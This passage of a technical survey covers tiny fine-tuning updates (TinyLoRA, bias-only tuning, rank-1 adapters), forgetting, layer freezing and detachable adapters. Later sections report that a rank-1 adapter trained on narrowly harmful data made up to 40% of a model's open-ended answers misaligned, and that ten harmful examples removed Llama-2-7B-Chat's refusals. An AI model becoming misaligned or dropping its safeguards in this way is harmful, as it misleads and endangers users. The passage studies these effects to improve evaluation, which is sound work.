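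Two frozen layers, *W₁* and *W₂*, replace each target layer *W**. Large shifts keep every neuron in the wide layer switched on, so the ReLU passes all values through, and the next layer's shifts subtract the excess. The scales then have to satisfy

W₂ΓW₁ = Σₖ γₖ cₖbₖᵀ = W*

where *cₖ* is column *k* of *W₂* and *bₖ*ᵀ is row *k* of *W₁*. Each neuron contributes a fixed rank-1 matrix, and its scale γₖ sets how much of that matrix goes into the sum. The target has *d*² entries and the wide layer has *d*² neurons, so there are as many equations as unknowns. Giannou and colleagues show that random weights make these equations solvable with probability 1.

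For example, suppose *d* is 2 and the target swaps the two entries of its input. Four frozen neurons can do this:

| Neuron | Input before scaling | Direction of its output | Trained scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (1, 0) | −2 |
| 2 | x₂ | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ | (0, 1) | 3 |
| 4 | x₁ + x₂ | (1, −1) | 2 |

The contributions add up to (x₂, x₁). A shift of 5 keeps all four neurons on, and the next layer subtracts (15, 5). With other scales, the same four neurons could apply any other 2 × 2 matrix.

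For a target of width *d* = 4,096, the wide layer needs 16.8 million neurons, and its two frozen matrices contain 137 billion weights for each layer of the target. The trainer also sets 16.8 million scales, as many as there are weights in the target's matrix, so the update is small only relative to the frozen network. If the target's matrices have rank *r*, a wide layer of *dr* neurons is enough. With connections that carry parts of the input around some layers, the random network can be as narrow as the target, but it then needs *d* + 1 layers for each target layer.

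A language model of width 4,096 usually has 4,096 scales in each normalization layer, far fewer than the theorem requires for a target layer of that width. Giannou and colleagues leave transformers as an open problem and note that gradient descent may not find the settings they construct.

### Learned biases that switch neurons off

Biases are sufficient even without trained scales. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, study a network with one hidden layer,

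y = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

in which the weights *aᵢ* and *wᵢ* are random and only the biases *bᵢ* are trained. For any continuous function on a bounded region, they prove that a wide enough network can approximate it as closely as desired, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

Their proof switches off almost every neuron. A classic theorem shows that some ordinary network with a finite number of neurons approximates the function. A wide enough random layer contains, by chance, a close copy of each of those neurons. The proof gives these copies the biases they need and gives every other neuron a bias so negative that its ReLU returns zero throughout the region.

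Finding the copies by chance takes a very wide layer. Suppose the random weights lie between −1 and 1 and a copy has to match each weight to within 0.01. Each weight then matches with probability 1/100. A neuron with two inputs and one output has three weights, so about one random neuron in a million will match. A neuron for 28 × 28 images and ten classes has 794 weights, and the chance falls to one in 10¹⁵⁸⁸. Williams and colleagues describe the widths in their proof as "exceedingly massive" and treat the argument purely as a proof of existence.

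Trained biases needed far fewer neurons in their experiments. The researchers fixed one random layer of 32,000 neurons and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, including classifying handwritten digits and clothing. Accuracy was close to that of a network with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained, and significantly worse on only one task. Swapping one set of 32,000 biases for another turns a digit classifier into a clothing classifier without changing any weights.

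### Bias vectors in a language model

A bias adds the same vector for every input, unlike a rank-1 update. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that, on standard mathematics tests, training only such vectors across the layers can match full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The bias-only method in *Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 numbers in a 7.6-billion-parameter model.

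Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, examined what these vectors do. The vector in the last layer works much like the one-number update to the logit of "Yes". It mainly affects the first token of the answer, raising the probability of openings such as "To" and "Step". The model then continues from that opening.

### TinyLoRA: thirteen numbers for 196 matrices

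Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the rank-1 pieces that make up each frozen matrix and keeps the two strongest, *UΣV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are their input directions, the columns of *U* their output directions, and Σ holds their strengths. The update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

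where each *Pᵢ* is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix and only the numbers *v₁* to *v_u* are trained. Suppose the two strengths are 10 and 8, and *P₁* has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting *v₁* to 0.1 raises the first strength to 11 and lowers the second to 7.2. A typical random *P₁* would also send part of each input direction to the other's output direction.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in these experiments, has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 196 in total. Even one number per matrix would mean training 196 numbers, so TinyLoRA makes several matrices share the same vector *v*. At the extreme, all 196 matrices share a single number. Each matrix has its own singular directions, so the shared numbers change each one differently.

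Thirteen trained numbers thus change all 196 matrices, and merging the update generally changes nearly all of their billions of weights. TinyLoRA also gives the trainer little control over which inputs the update affects, because its input directions are fixed in advance as the ones each frozen matrix amplifies most. An ordinary adapter can instead learn an input direction that rarely occurs in other text.

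Morris and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems, by sampling four answers to each problem and rewarding correct ones. They report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120.

They attribute the difference to how much information the update must store under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, while supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every word of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect the result. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) complicate this explanation in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first trained a larger adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA model to match its token probabilities on answers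 that the TinyLoRA model itself had written. This method gives feedback on every token, yet it earned about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own answers may therefore matter more than keeping the feedback sparse.

### How large was the gain?

The size of the gain on GSM8K depends heavily on which baseline is right:

| Result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K | No update | Small update | Larger update |
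|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 76% | 91% (13 numbers) | 95% (120 numbers) |
| Morris and colleagues, supervised training | 76% | 83% (13 numbers) | 84% (120 numbers) |
| Morris and colleagues, later table | 88.2% | 91.8% (13 numbers) | 92.2% (196 numbers) |

In the later table, the untrained model has a baseline of 88.2%, and 76.0% is the score of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. From the 88.2% baseline, training the 13 numbers adds 3.6 points instead of 15. Morris and colleagues took the table's baselines from another paper, so part of that gain may also come from differences in the test setup. The 95% figure is doubtful too, because elsewhere in the paper it is the share of the total improvement that training 120 numbers recovers, and this model never scores above 92.8% in the later table.

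Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, ran TinyLoRA on ten models and measured the baselines themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 90.9% on GSM8K without an update, and training 1 to 16 numbers with reinforcement learning raised that by at most 0.4 points. They trained it on problems harder than GSM8K's, so this is not an exact replication, but the result leaves little reason to believe in a 15-point gain.

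Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning. On MATH-500, a harder test, training four numbers added 6.9 points and training 256 added 16.9, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA with 81 million parameters. The method also depends on the core, since Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points with up to four numbers.

### A rank-1 adapter on every matrix

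In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on each of 448 matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the core. The researchers trained them by supervised learning on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

| Test | Core | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
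|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Ward and colleagues used another language model to interpret the 448 signals *v*·*x*, which determine how strongly each adapter acts, and found that 22% had one clear meaning. One of these responds to the word "Wait". They recorded the signals only on the training texts, so the results don't show how strongly the adapters act on ordinary text.

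Without the attention adapters, the model still did better than the core, but without the MLP adapters it did worse than the core on one of the three tests, so removing part of the update did not simply bring the model closer to the core.

### What 26 bytes can specify

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. If the core, the random matrices and the rule for picking tokens are fixed, changing these numbers can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, or about 4 × 10⁶². Those models cover only a small share of the possible behaviors. For example, a list of 209 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰⁹ possible sets of answers, so at least half of those sets can't be produced by any setting of the 13 numbers.

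This limit on the number of models an update can reach does not limit how many inputs each model answers differently from the core. For example, a one-bit update can reach only two models, but these could be the core and a model that answers "Yes" to everything, which differ on nearly every input.

Training very few parameters can even make it harder to keep a change local. Suppose someone wants to change the answers to only 40 particular questions out of 1,000. There are about 2²³⁸ ways to choose the 40, so a 208-bit update can specify at most about one in a billion of those choices. An update this small can target a group of inputs only if the core already processes that group differently from the rest.

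The count does provide a guarantee about accuracy on the training task. Zhu and colleagues consider an adapter that takes *C* bits to store and *m* training problems. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on new problems is no more than

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

below its accuracy on the training problems, apart from a factor for the randomness of sampled answers. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, this is about 10 percentage points. Fewer bits leave fewer adapters to choose from, which makes it less likely that one of them fits the training problems by luck.

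The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues say it fails when the subject changes, unless labeled examples from the new subject are available. An adapter trained on word problems could pass this test and still give different answers to questions about cooking.

### Are the abilities already in the core?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the core already contains the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training changes only the style, for example by making answers longer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* also concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills. The counting argument supports a weak form of this view, since 208 bits cannot hold much mathematics, so most of the method must come from the core. But the biases trained by Williams and colleagues also worked by selecting among frozen neurons,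 and they turned untrained, random weights into classifiers. Training can therefore select parts of a network without selecting an ability the network already has.

When Qwen2.5-7B samples tokens according to their probabilities, it solves 64.9% of GSM8K, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that training 64 numbers adds 15.8 points. When it always takes the most probable token, it solves 88.0% with no update, and training 64 numbers adds only 1.0 point. The core's most probable tokens were mostly right already, and the update mainly made the model sample them more often.

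The pattern on MATH-500 is similar. With 256 trained numbers, the sampled score reached 60.4%, below the 64.0% that the core scores when it always picks the most probable token. The large LoRA reached 72.0%. So for this model, the evidence fits selection well for tiny updates and less well for large ones.

Some tiny updates correct a simple fault. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often gets stuck repeating itself when it always takes the most probable token. Training two numbers raised its GSM8K score by 27.3 points, and Kulkarni and colleagues attribute part of the gain to stopping the repetition. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to change a robot's style of movement, specifically how high it carries an object.

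On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 64 numbers raised GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 80.5% even when the model always took the most probable token, so more reliable sampling cannot explain that gain. Zhu and colleagues interpret their own results as new capabilities because the gains carry over to new problems, but a change of format would carry over too. Their general-knowledge test accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a box, so a frozen core that gives the correct answer without the box gets no credit.

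An evaluator needs to know which behaviors a tiny update can bring out, whether or not the core already had them. Searching for these behaviors is feasible when the update has only one to four numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues searched updates of this size without gradients, using about 500 trials of 256 problems each. An evaluator who knows the core and the random matrices could use the same method to look for settings that produce a harmful behavior. Each trial had a standard error of about three percentage points, so the search could miss small effects. It also became unreliable at 64 numbers.

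## Measurements of how far behavior moves outside the training task

An evaluator who cannot search every setting of an update can still measure how one training run changed the rest of the model's behavior. Most of these measurements come from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while learning something new, in which researchers train a model on one task and test it on others. In several experiments, the change in the model's outputs on the new task predicts forgetting much better than the change in its weights does, although later tests have given conflicting results about how reliable this is. Models trained with low-rank adapters usually forget less than fully fine-tuned models, but they also tend to learn less. Even when the number of trained parameters is fixed, the effect on other tasks depends heavily on where those parameters are in the model and on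 what the training data contain.

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy, so it reflects only part of the change in behavior. Suppose a core answers 70 of 100 unrelated questions correctly. An updated model could get the 30 questions the core missed right and 30 of the other 70 wrong, which would change 60 answers but leave accuracy at 70%. A ten-point loss shows only that at least ten answers changed.

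### KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best one was the average KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on inputs *x* from the new task:

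average over new-task x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

A trainer can compute this without any data from the old tasks.

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat under many conditions, so Shenfeld and colleagues did most of this search on a three-layer network. They first trained it to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counts as correct, so very different output distributions can be equally accurate.

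Suppose the original model, given an image of a 4, assigns 60% probability to "4", 10% to "8" and 30% to "9". One trained model assigns these labels 85%, 14% and 1%, and another assigns 1%, 98% and 1%. Both choose an even label 99% of the time, but the divergence from the original is 0.78 nats for the first and 3.25 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends to end near the first solution because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives. Supervised training ends near the second if every even digit in its training data is labeled "8".

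For each candidate, the researchers fitted a curve to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Quantity measured in the small network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, largest singular value | 0.58 |
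| Change in weights, squared and weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Change in activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't score rank because every training method produced full-rank updates, so the experiment did not test whether confining an update to low rank reduces forgetting. They couldn't score the number of changed weights either. Reinforcement learning had seemed to change only a few weights, but this was a rounding effect of a 16-bit number format and disappeared when they trained with 32 bits.

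An intervention gives stronger evidence for the law than the correlations do. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labeling of the digits would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence, then trained the network on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. It forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. In the language models, the same kind of curve fit less well, with an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in their estimates. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

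The law describes what tends to happen when ordinary training adjusts weights that many tasks share. It cannot hold for every kind of update. Changing the stored answers in the lookup table described earlier can produce a very large divergence on the new task without changing any other output. Another update could change every output except those on the new task.

A guarantee needs the divergence on the old task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

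B · √(H·D / 2)

where *B* is the range of the reward, *H* the length of an answer in tokens, and *D* the average divergence per token on that old task. For answers of 200 tokens scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss of accuracy to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Limiting the divergence on new-task data protects the old task only if the two kinds of data are sufficiently similar.

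### Replications and disputes from 2026

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute the difference to training on answers that the model currently produces. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when they had the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

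Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen training settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two sets of learning rates and batch sizes. The model trained with the gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised training. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and left earlier abilities essentially intact.

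This weakens the claim that training on the model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the KL law, which concerns how far the outputs moved, regardless of the training method. The gentler settings probably moved the outputs less, as a lower learning rate usually does.

A more direct test gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the divergence on the training data for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger divergence went with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another, BioASQ. Each correlation rests on only six trained models, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The results are a reason to doubt that the small network's R² of 0.96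 carries over to language models, but they are too weak to refute the law.

### Do low-rank adapters forget less?

The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, became the standard answer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) later showed both effects in BERT. It trained BERT on a sequence of language tasks and measured how much accuracy the model lost on the earlier ones. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9 points on average, and LoRA lost 0.6. But the fully fine-tuned model still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%. Since LoRA had forgotten almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

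Low rank alone does not guarantee this result. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced accuracy on the model's original domain, and that limiting how much sensitive weights could change recovered about four points. In the earlier comparison with trained prefixes, LoRA lowered a Llama model's general-knowledge score by more than nine points. Forgetting also varies among LoRA variants. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) reports especially severe forgetting in LoRA-GA, a variant designed to imitate the gradient of full fine-tuning.

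Parts of a single adapter can have opposite effects. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) cites *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning* (Shuttleworth and colleagues, 2025), which found that LoRA adds strong new singular directions to the weights. Weakening those directions can reduce forgetting.

David and colleagues found something similar in adapters they had deliberately damaged. They trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that kept their correct final answers but came with worked solutions to other problems. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from the core's 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the damaged adapter by keeping only its strongest direction and storing each number in one bit, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the core's.

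The models also answered 72 sets of questions that differed from GSM8K to varying degrees. On harder mathematics, an adapter trained on correct solutions kept only 44% of the core's accuracy. The damaged and compressed adapter kept 97%, although the two performed about equally well on GSM8K. Training on correct solutions thus raised accuracy by a few points on GSM8K but reduced it by more than half on a closely related task, even though every core weight was frozen.

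The comparison doesn't show that compression makes adapters local, because the adapter that kept 97% was also trained on different data from the one that kept 44%. The size of the updates doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the clean adapter still did worse after the researchers matched the norms of the two updates.

### Freezing the lower layers

A trainer can also confine an update to certain layers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. To control exactly what their model knew, they pretrained it on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

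After all the training on new people, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the first group. It then answered 96% of the questions about the other half correctly. They conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to use it for the task. Before this retraining, though, a user would have gotten wrong answers to about four questions in five.

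The researchers traced the loss mainly to the lowest layers and input embeddings, and repeated the training with these frozen:

| Training on the new people | Accuracy on the first group | Accuracy on the new people |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| All layers trained, 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |

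Freezing the lower layers did not hurt performance on the new task and quadrupled accuracy on the old one, but the model still answered more than half of the old questions incorrectly. Mixing in old data without freezing any layers worked much better.

On real tasks, the best number of frozen layers depended on what the model was learning:

| Layers frozen throughout | Jailbreak rate after harmful training | Average score on eight tasks | Success of factual edits | New concepts memorized |
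|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 47.4% | 62.5% | 36.0% |
| Lowest 3 | 79.6% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 33.7% |
| Lowest 6 | 1.2% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 30.3% |

The first column comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in the test until ten training examples made it comply with nearly all of them. With six layers frozen, the same examples had almost no effect. Zheng and colleagues say that this is not a defense against jailbreaks, and someone who wanted the model to comply could train those layers too. The last two columns show how much freezing hurts when a model has to learn new facts. The researchers raised those scores to 70.9% and 42.2% by training all layers on the first batch and then freezing only the lowest one or two.

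### Forgetting in the output matrix

Damage can occur outside the lower layers. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued training several small language models on Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. They repeated the run with different groups of weights frozen. Much of the forgetting came from the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

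At each position in the training text, the gradient for the row of token *t* is

(pₜ − 1{t is the correct next token}) · h

where *h* is the final activation and *pₜ* the probability that the model gave the token. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text is never the correct token, so every step pushes its logit down a little. The pushes are tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size. With the usual settings, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ therefore moves a weight 91% as far as a steady gradient of 10⁻³. After thousands of steps, the model has become much less likely to use words that the new data never contained.

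When Han and colleagues trained models on Korean, freezing the rarely used part of the output matrix removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed only 0.4% to 12.3%. Each model was run at the learning rate at which it learned Korean best, and the smallest model, the sixth setting, collapsed at that rate. When they trained on English instructions instead, the output matrix accounted for little of the forgetting and the MLPs for much more, so which weights account for the forgetting depends on the training data.

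This may explain part of LoRA's advantage, because its users commonly leave the output matrix frozen. When Han and colleagues kept the adapter's rank the same but also trained the output matrix, forgetting rose 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another. An evaluator told only that a developer used "LoRA with rank 16" would not know whether the output matrix was trained.

The content of the training data made a similarly large difference. After training on equal amounts of text, the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M predicted other text worse by 0.04 nats per token when the training text was mathematics, 0.08 when it was code and 0.66 when it was Korean. The learning rates and test texts varied somewhat between the runs, but hardly enough to account for a 15-fold difference.

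### The same number of parameters in different places

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) held the number of trained parameters fixed and varied only which ones they trained. They added a low-rank adapter to a model, froze one of the adapter's two factors, and trained a small subset of the entries in the other. They picked the subset either at random or by measuring, before training, which entries had the largest or most consistent gradients.

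Under reinforcement learning, how much the model learned depended heavily on which entries were trained. Qwen2.5-7B started at 53.6% on MATH-500. Training 50,000 random entries raised this to 55.2%, while training 50,000 chosen ones raised it to as much as 76.0%, slightly above the full adapter's 74.6%. Under supervised training, random entries did nearly as well as chosen ones. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how similar the gradients are from step to step. In supervised training, they point in similar directions, so almost any entry accumulates a useful change. In reinforcement learning, they are nearly unrelated, so most entries drift back and forth.

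The researchers also compared how far each update moved the weights with how far it moved the predictions. For 100 mathematics problems, they listed the 25 most probable next tokens at each position before and after training. They measured overlap as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists, so if 20 of the 25 are the same, the overlap is 20/30, or 67%. With random entries, the lists hardly changed even when the norm of the update was about as large as with chosen entries. Chosen entries tend to move 1.4 to 2.1 times as far during training, but this is too small a difference to explain the result.

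Most of the chosen entries were in the first few layers, while the predictions changed most in the later ones. This supports the earlier point that confining an update to a layer limits only where the change begins. The experiment shows that position affects how much the outputs change, but it didn't test how far the change spreads to other subjects, because the test problems came from the same subject as the training data.

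A compression experiment by David and colleagues also shows that a smaller change in the weights can produce a larger change in behavior. They compressed an adapter for Mistral-7B in two ways. The version with weights closer to the original adapter's kept 3% of the improvement from training, while the version with weights slightly further away kept 86%.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, tested whether a model applies a lesson only where it should. They trained LoRA adapters on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or on only eight early, middle or late ones, to teach the model new words, facts, rules of behavior, causal rules and procedures. They then tested it on near misses, which are prompts that resemble the training examples but to which the lesson doesn't apply. For instance, a model that had learned to give a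 special response in one situation should not give it in a similar one.

For new words, an adapter confined to the early layers worked best. It learned 97.2% of the words and handled 68.0% of the near misses correctly, compared with 99.7% and 39.7% for an adapter on all layers. But it applied the words in new kinds of sentences only about half as often. For rules of behavior, confining the adapter lowered accuracy on near misses. The adapter on all layers handled 89.6% of them correctly, the one on the middle layers 85.8%, and the one on the late layers about 64%. The late-layer adapter had learned the response almost perfectly but often gave it when it should have withheld it.

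These patterns largely persisted when Ramnauth and Scassellati quadrupled the rank of the confined adapters to match the full adapter's parameter count. Adapters confined to the middle layers also did better than those confined to the late layers on near misses for behavioral rules in all five models tested. The lessons were artificial. The researchers also did not measure performance on unrelated benchmarks, so the study covers behavior at the edge of an update's scope but not far outside it.

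### A push that all inputs share

A low-rank adapter can in principle treat every input differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much it does so in practice. If *ΔW* is the adapter's update, *z*(*x*) the activation for input *x*, and *μ* the average activation over inputs, then what the adapter adds is

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

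Only the second term varies with the input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, an adapter reduced to the first, constant term kept 85% of its improvement. A single trained vector per layer, which the model adds at every position of every input, matched a rank-8 LoRA in average accuracy (74.6% versus 74.5%). This agrees with the results on trained biases in the previous section.

When Gröger and colleagues removed the shared term, the varying part of the adapters kept 61% to 84% of the improvement, depending on the removal method. On these tasks, either part alone could produce most of the improvement.

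A LoRA adapter that mostly pushes in one fixed direction on its trained task doesn't necessarily push on unrelated inputs, because the average *μ* comes only from task inputs. A trained vector that the model adds everywhere does push on unrelated inputs, by construction. Suppose a rank-1 adapter *uv*ᵀ receives three task inputs for which *v*·*z* is 9, 10 and 11. The shared term is then 10*u* and accounts for more than 99% of the squared size of the push. If *v*·*z* is 0 for a question about cooking, the adapter adds nothing there, and if *v*·*z* is 10, the adapter adds the full 10*u*. An evaluator has to run the adapter on unrelated text to find out which case applies.

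### Narrow training that changes general conduct

An adapter can also change how a model behaves on questions unrelated to the adapter's training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained low-rank adapters on narrowly harmful data and asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and nearly all were coherent. A single rank-1 adapter was enough. Misalignment can therefore spread without a large update, and neither a low rank nor a normal score on knowledge tests is evidence that it hasn't.

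### What locality tests miss

A model with the kind of adapter just described could pass the usual locality test from model editing, because it might still correctly name the team Messi plays for. To detect changes in behavior outside the training task, the test would have to include open-ended questions about advice, intentions and values, and a grader who checks more than factual accuracy.

Most tests also measure behavior after only one edit. Ramnauth and Scassellati cite several studies in which individual edits appeared successful, but many edits together damaged earlier ones, disrupted related knowledge, weakened safety or caused the model to break down. This matters for a model that keeps learning after release, because small changes that each pass a test can add up.

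An average over several categories can hide a serious loss in one of them. Joshi and colleagues measure retention over nine categories, including code, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. If a model lost 45 points on refusals and nothing elsewhere, the average would fall by only five. They therefore report some results by category, but many comparisons of training methods use only the average.

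A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may still have knowledge that it fails to show. In the experiment with invented biographies, a test at the end of training would have suggested that the model had lost about 80% of what it knew, but brief retraining recovered nearly all of that knowledge. Such recovery is helpful when the knowledge is useful, but a small later update could also bring back a dangerous ability that the model had only stopped showing.

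Because a frozen core keeps the original model available, a better test is fairly easy to run. An evaluator can take text on any subject, including conversations with actual users, and compute the KL divergence between the original and updated models' predictions, as Mitchell and colleagues did for edits. This requires no benchmark or correct answers. The evaluator still has to choose the text, and someone has to read the passages where the two models disagree most, because a large divergence may reflect only a difference in style.

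## Detachable and gated adapters: when outputs stay exactly the same

An updated model performs the same computation as its frozen core after an operator detaches the update, and also on any input for which a gate in front of the update stays shut. In both cases the outputs match exactly, even on inputs nobody has tested, so nobody has to measure how far the model has moved from its core. Neither guarantee covers the model's behavior while the update is active, and a gate narrow enough to stay shut on unrelated inputs tends to miss rewordings of the inputs that should open it.

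### What detaching an adapter restores

When a low-rank adapter stored in a separate file is removed, each layer uses only the frozen *W*. The model then gives the same probabilities as the core on every input, whatever the adapter's rank, norm or training data, provided the software and numerical precision stay the same.

An operator who finds a fault can therefore go back to a model that evaluators have already tested. An investigator can rerun a harmful request with and without the adapter to see whether the adapter caused the answer.

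A developer who fine-tunes all the weights can get the same guarantee by keeping a copy of the originals. Adapters mainly reduce the storage needed to keep many versions. At the file sizes given earlier for GPT-3, a thousand adapters take up 35 gigabytes on top of the core's 350, while a thousand full copies take up 350,000 gigabytes.

Merging the adapter into *W* weakens the guarantee, because rounding means that subtracting the adapter later may not restore *W* exactly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the merged weight rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961. To get the core back exactly, the operator has to reload the original *W*. An operator who has kept neither *W* nor the adapter can't reverse the merge.

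Detaching an adapter does not undo what the model did with it attached, such as sending messages or changing files. The adapter can also affect later answers. If a conversation continues after the adapter is detached, the core's input includes the adapted model's earlier replies. The core computes its original function, but on text it might never have produced itself. The same happens when the input includes a memory file written with the adapter attached.

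### Testing a claim of exact reversibility

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, makes detachability a design principle under the name "reversible behavioral learning". An "unload" operation deletes the update and leaves the frozen core. A recoverability factor measures the result:

RF = 1 − KL(core ‖ restored model) / KL(core ‖ adapted model)

If an adapter shifts the outputs by 2 nats and 0.5 nats of that shift remain after the rollback, the factor is 0.75. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Konduru reports a factor of 1 after unloading the adapter and 0 after direct changes to the weights.

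The score of 1 follows from the construction, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. The score of 0 arises because Konduru kept no copy of the original weights, so the "restored" model was exactly as far from the core as the adapted one. A saved copy would also have scored 1. Konduru also argues that anyone without the original weights faces a hard inverse problem, but someone who still has the update can subtract it to recover the originals, up to rounding. The comparison is good evidence for keeping the original weights, which a frozen core does automatically, but it shows no further advantage of adapters.

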